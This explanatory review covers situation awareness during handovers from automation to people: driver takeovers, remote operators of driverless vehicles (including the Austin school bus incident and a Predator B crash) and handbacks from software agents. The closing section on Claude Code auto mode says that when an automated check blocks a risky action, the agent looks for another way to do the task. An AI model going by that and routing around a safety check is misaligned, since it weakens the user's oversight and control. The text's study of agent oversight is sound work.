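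Explanations can also make people trust and rely on automation too much. The National Academies cite experiments in which this happened, in some cases even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. A driver who sees "lane closed ahead" next to a tidy drawing of the road may assume the rest of the drawing is right too, even if it fails to show that a lane closes 200 metres later.

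Giving people information before they need it is one way to avoid overloading them. In a simulated ship-navigation task in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people followed a decision aid's advice more and avoided collisions better when they were told in advance which features of the situation it used. On the test track, though, some drivers crashed despite being told about the automation's limits. The people steering the ships had to decide whether to accept each piece of advice, so they had regular chances to use what they had learned, while the drivers had no reason to think about the limits for half an hour.

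People who have time to compare a recommendation with the traffic, such as air traffic controllers, could plausibly benefit from extra information without any drawback. Nobody has shown this for a driver who must take over within seconds. She would probably gain most from seeing the one fact she lacks, and she would need to see it without searching a crowded display.

### Whether a machine can be aware

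Scoring a car and driver as a pair treats the car's data as a kind of awareness, and researchers disagree about whether that is justified. In the 1990s, Endsley held that situational awareness exists only in a person's mind and that a technical system only supplies information. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley argued that as AI becomes more capable, people and AI will increasingly need shared awareness of the task, each other and how they are dividing the work.

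The National Academies write in their report that AI systems will need to develop awareness of the world, their human teammates and themselves. In a footnote, they define self-awareness as a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, which does not imply consciousness. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 2,860 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, also count robots and software among the things that can have situation awareness.

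Stanton and colleagues had already attributed some awareness to devices, at least in the sense that devices hold relevant information. This makes the term very broad. The gas analyser compares a reading with a threshold and displays a warning that prolonged exposure could be dangerous. But whoever chose the threshold made that forecast, and the analyser would give the same warning in an empty building. Stanton (2023) avoids part of this difficulty by describing awareness as emerging from the whole system of people and technology, though a designer still has to decide which information each part should hold.

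Critics of treating AI as a teammate object that machines lack robust mental models and have only limited self-awareness. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in an online group of human factors researchers, summarises the dispute. Defenders reply that a teammate doesn't need human abilities, and point to search-and-rescue dogs. The comparison helps to show that a partner can be useful without thinking like a person, but dogs can also notice and react to things nobody trained them to find, which critics doubt software can do reliably.

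A narrow use of the word "awareness" seems defensible for handovers. Engineers can check whether a car's data about an object are correct, whether the software has classified it properly and whether the forecast of its movement comes true. Describing the Uber car's failure in Tempe as perception without stable comprehension or projection identifies which parts of the software failed, and doesn't require believing that the car experienced something.

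The critics' objection still matters in practice. A car can compare its picture of the situation with the driver's only on items its engineers have provided for. Calling such a car "aware" could lead its driver to expect the general alertness of another person. The National Academies leave open whether a system that tracks its own limits would hand over control better. Researchers could test this by comparing takeovers with and without such tracking, whether or not they call it awareness.

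## Remote operators and software agents

A driver who looks up from a book to take over from an automated car has felt the car speed up and slow down, and she probably remembers which motorway she is on. When a driverless taxi stops at a closed lane and sends a request to a control room, the person who answers may be hundreds of miles away and may have been helping a different car a minute earlier. The user of a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can be in a similar position, because the agent may have worked for half an hour on files and web pages that the user has never opened.

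### Remote driving and remote advice

Remote operators can help a driverless vehicle in two main ways. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates using live video. In remote assistance, the operator answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. European Union rules let a remote assistant confirm a manoeuvre, change the route or start a minimum risk manoeuvre, according to *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026). The vehicle remains responsible for steering and braking.

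The operator takes over the whole driving task only in remote driving, and then needs a picture of the traffic that stays current from second to second. An operator who advises the car makes a single decision and may need only one fact, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through.

Delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote advice. If video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the operator and a command takes another 150 to get back, a car doing 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on driverless vehicles in the United States from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. A delay of 300 milliseconds is unlikely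 to matter when a stationary car needs advice about a road closure.

### What a remote operator lacks

The review *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes what operators lose by not being in the vehicle. They can't feel acceleration, which makes speed hard to judge. Camera images give fewer cues to depth, and any sound from the road competes with the noise of the control room. Operators are also in no danger, and some have said the work feels like a game.

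The biggest difference from an ordinary takeover is that a remote operator starts with no knowledge of the journey, whereas even a driver playing a game on a tablet may have absorbed something about it. The review cites field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. Operators took about 29 seconds to become aware of the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy, and 162 seconds when it couldn't specify the problem.

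Some of that gap may arise because problems a vehicle can't identify are also harder for people to understand. But even 29 seconds is longer than most time budgets researchers have tested with drivers, so a vehicle that depends on a remote driver has to be able to stop safely first.

Operators can also forget which way their camera is pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned his robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He thought it was pointing ahead and drove the robot into the crowd.

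Vehicles can give remote operators information that a driver in the seat would lack, such as views from several cameras and reports from other cars, but more information doesn't always help. In experiments for the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people who watched driving videos had worse awareness when a rear-view picture accompanied the front view. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen. A driver changing lanes still needs to know what is behind her, so the rear-view result may mean that operators should get that view only when their task requires it.

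Schrank and colleagues tested three views of a busy junction on 37 people acting as remote assistants: the driver's view, a view from above and behind the vehicle, and a view looking straight down. The driver's view makes objects easy to recognise, but a lorry can hide what is behind it. The straight-down view avoids this and preserves distances, but objects are harder to identify. The view affected how long people took to decide, and the most suitable one depended on the situation.

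The researchers also used data from the vehicle's sensors to place boxes around other road users, which helped to compensate for fog. In an earlier experiment by the same group, such boxes had reduced collisions and improved awareness. As with other highlighting, though, operators who rely on the boxes could miss a pedestrian without one.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

Companies save little money if every driverless car needs its own operator. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people each watched three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They only had to identify vehicles that needed help and pass them to an imaginary colleague. Awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to request help for vehicles that didn't need it.

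A second article on the same experiment, Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), helps to explain these needless calls. Operators were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. The operators couldn't see the passengers, and one participant described starting to doubt that a long stop was deliberate.

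The border around a vehicle's video normally turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. The researchers sometimes left this alert out, and people then intervened more, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected people to miss more problems. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border had reassured people that the system had registered the stop. Alternatively, people used to the alert may have taken its absence as a sign of a fault. The researchers also left the alert out only in a vehicle's last event of the trial, when people may have been more tired or impatient.

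The vehicle's text message had the strongest influence. When the vehicle requested help, people provided it 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94% of the time. Relying on the messages is efficient if they are right. But if a stuck vehicle reports that it is waiting at traffic lights, an operator who relies on the message has the same problem as a driver facing a silent failure.

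One person can also watch several vehicles more easily than help them. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people up to four requests at once and compared three ways of guiding the vehicles. Participants clearly preferred planning a path, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide the vehicle's trajectory. The number of vehicles one person can handle therefore depends partly on how they have to guide them.

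### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Markey asked seven US companies about their remote operators. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' letters with figures that some of them later gave Markey's office.

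| Company | Can an operator drive the vehicle? | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, though staff can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
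| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph function outside training. Tesla's remote operators can start driving only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, which gives them time to look around first. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than monitoring them, and return to a pool after each request, so this ratio isn't comparable to the five to seven vehicles that people monitored best in the experiment. According to Waymo's letter, a car receives its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and usually resolves the question itself before an agent replies.

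None of the seven companies would disclose how often operators intervene. Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on that rate. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, the agents could answer at most about one every three miles.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If other companies' cars are improving in the same way, their operators will be left with stranger and probably harder cases, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

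### A wrong answer in Austin

A narrow question lets an operator answer quickly, but the answer can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that another vehicle then passed the bus, and that the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

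Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The assurances are more believable when the car can check the advice against what it detects. If an operator suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, the car can wait. In Austin, the car needed help because it was unsure about the bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

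In the report, the senator also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. The agent was in Michigan, so the longer delay from Waymo's centres in the Philippines wasn't responsible. An error of perception or comprehension seems more likely. The agent may have missed the stop arms, or thought the passing vehicle meant that the bus was no longer loading. The agent might have caught either mistake by checking the live picture again just before the car moved.

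Remote advice also comes too late for most emergencies. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked without remote help but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Two consoles near Nogales

A remote operator can lose awareness of the controls as well as the surroundings. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) summarises the crash of a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft, near Nogales, Arizona, at about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield.

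The station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally, a pilot flew the aircraft from one while a second person, typically a Border Patrol agent, operated its camera from the other. The accident narrative in Aviation Accident Summaries explains that levers that looked the same could do different things, depending on which console was in control. One lever controlled the engine's fuel on the console flying the aircraft. According to Flying's *Pilot Tricks by Remote Control*, the same lever on the camera console controlled the iris, which adjusts how much light the camera lets in.

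The pilot's console locked up, so the pilot transferred control to a second console. The fuel lever on that console was not set for flight, and the transfer shut the fuel valve. The engine lost power and the aircraft crashed, injuring nobody. AeroSafety World (2007) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist for switching consoles. The NTSB also cited the lack of a flight instructor in the ground station. The pilot had 3,571 flying hours but only 27 on this type of aircraft, according to the NTSB's accident brief.

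The same pilot stayed in charge during this handover from one console to another, and already knew about the flight but not what the lever would do after the switch. A spoken exchange like "You have the flight controls" would not have supplied that knowledge, because there was no second pilot to check the settings. Setting the second console's levers to match the first would have kept the fuel flowing, and a designer could make the system block a transfer until they match.

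Distance probably made the mistake harder to recover from. A pilot on board would have heard and felt the engine stop, but a pilot in a ground station has to find the loss of power on a display.

### What a software agent should hand back

Many software agents now run on language models, which are programs that have been trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A handback occurs when an agent returns a task to its user, either because it has finished, can't continue or needs a decision, or because the user has interrupted it.

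Suppose a charity's manager asks an agent to move a mailing list of 4,200 people to a new email service. The agent stops when the service requires a paid plan. To take over safely, the manager needs five kinds of information:

| What the handback should contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal, as the agent interpreted it | Move every current subscriber to the new service |
| What the agent did | Imported the first 3,000 people and skipped the rest when it reached the free limit |
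| The present state | The old list is intact, and the new one is incomplete |
| What is uncertain | 40 addresses may belong to people who have unsubscribed |
| What nobody can undo | The service has sent 3,000 welcome emails |

If the agent hands back the task saying only that the import stopped at 3,000 people, the manager might delete the new list and start again, which would send those people a second welcome email. The stated goal also matters, because if the manager had wanted to move only people who donated last year, the agent would have made a mistake at the start, even though every later step worked.

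The levels of automation transparency described earlier cover most of this list, but irreversible actions should be listed separately. While a driver who takes over a car rarely needs to know every turn it has made, a user who takes over from a software agent may need to know about a single email it sent half an hour ago.

The manager often has more time than the driver approaching the cones, because an agent can often wait. She can spend 20 minutes reading the record before she acts, but it may be too long to read. An agent that performs one action every ten seconds for 40 minutes leaves 240 actions to check. At 15 seconds each, checking them would take an hour, longer than the agent spent on the work. The situation can also change while the agent waits, for example if a colleague edits the list.

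### Planning, checking and interrupting

Involving users before the work starts can help prepare them for a handback. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which the user and agent write a plan together. The user can take over parts of the task, and the agent must get approval before certain actions. In a user study, participants liked the joint planning, and ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with varying success. Four said the agent should need approval for payments.

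Five participants said they would want to do other things while the agent ran. For them, a request for approval would be much like a takeover request, since it would arrive while their attention was elsewhere. Having helped write the plan should make it easier to work out how far the agent has got, but only if the agent has kept to the plan. Their preferences don't show whether they would understand what they were approving after half an hour away.

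*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check the same system's work. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents but new to this one, tried three tasks chosen because they sometimes led to errors. The interface described every action and linked it to a screenshot of what the agent had seen. The researchers scored whether the person and agent together completed the task correctly. They had to adjust the criteria when participants changed what they wanted, which shows why a handback should restate the goal. A correct result doesn't prove that the person understood how the agent got there. These users also probably knew better than most where an agent is likely to go wrong.

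Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and users gave it more freedom as they gained experience. In the longest sessions, the agent worked alone for more than 40 minutes.

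Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. That could be a sensible use of attention, but people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

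Interruptions are weak evidence of awareness, because usage records don't show why a user did or didn't stop an agent. A user may stop an agent because she has spotted an error or just remembered something she forgot to ask for. Someone who never interrupts may be satisfied or may not be looking.

Researchers could test awareness more directly by adapting SAGAT. They would stop the agent, hide its record and ask users what it had changed, what remained to do and which actions were irreversible. Marking the answers should be easier than in many driving studies on real roads, because a computer can keep a complete record of what the agent did. The questions also needn't disrupt the takeover as much as they do when a car is nearing an obstacle, because the agent can wait. Researchers could then let users finish the task and check whether those who gave better answers made fewer mistakes.

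### When people approve every step

Requiring approval for each action may not keep the user in the loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This resembles the over-reliance that develops with other automation that rarely fails.

Anthropic has since replaced many of these requests with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in the company's own tests. The company announced the change in August, and in October it said the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of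 its plans.

That result concerns how well the check catches dangerous commands, not how much users know about the work. When the approval requests disappear, users who read them lose a running account of the task, while those who approved them without reading lose little awareness. If the check blocks an action, the agent can switch to a method the user didn't expect, so the handback should include the change and the reason for it.
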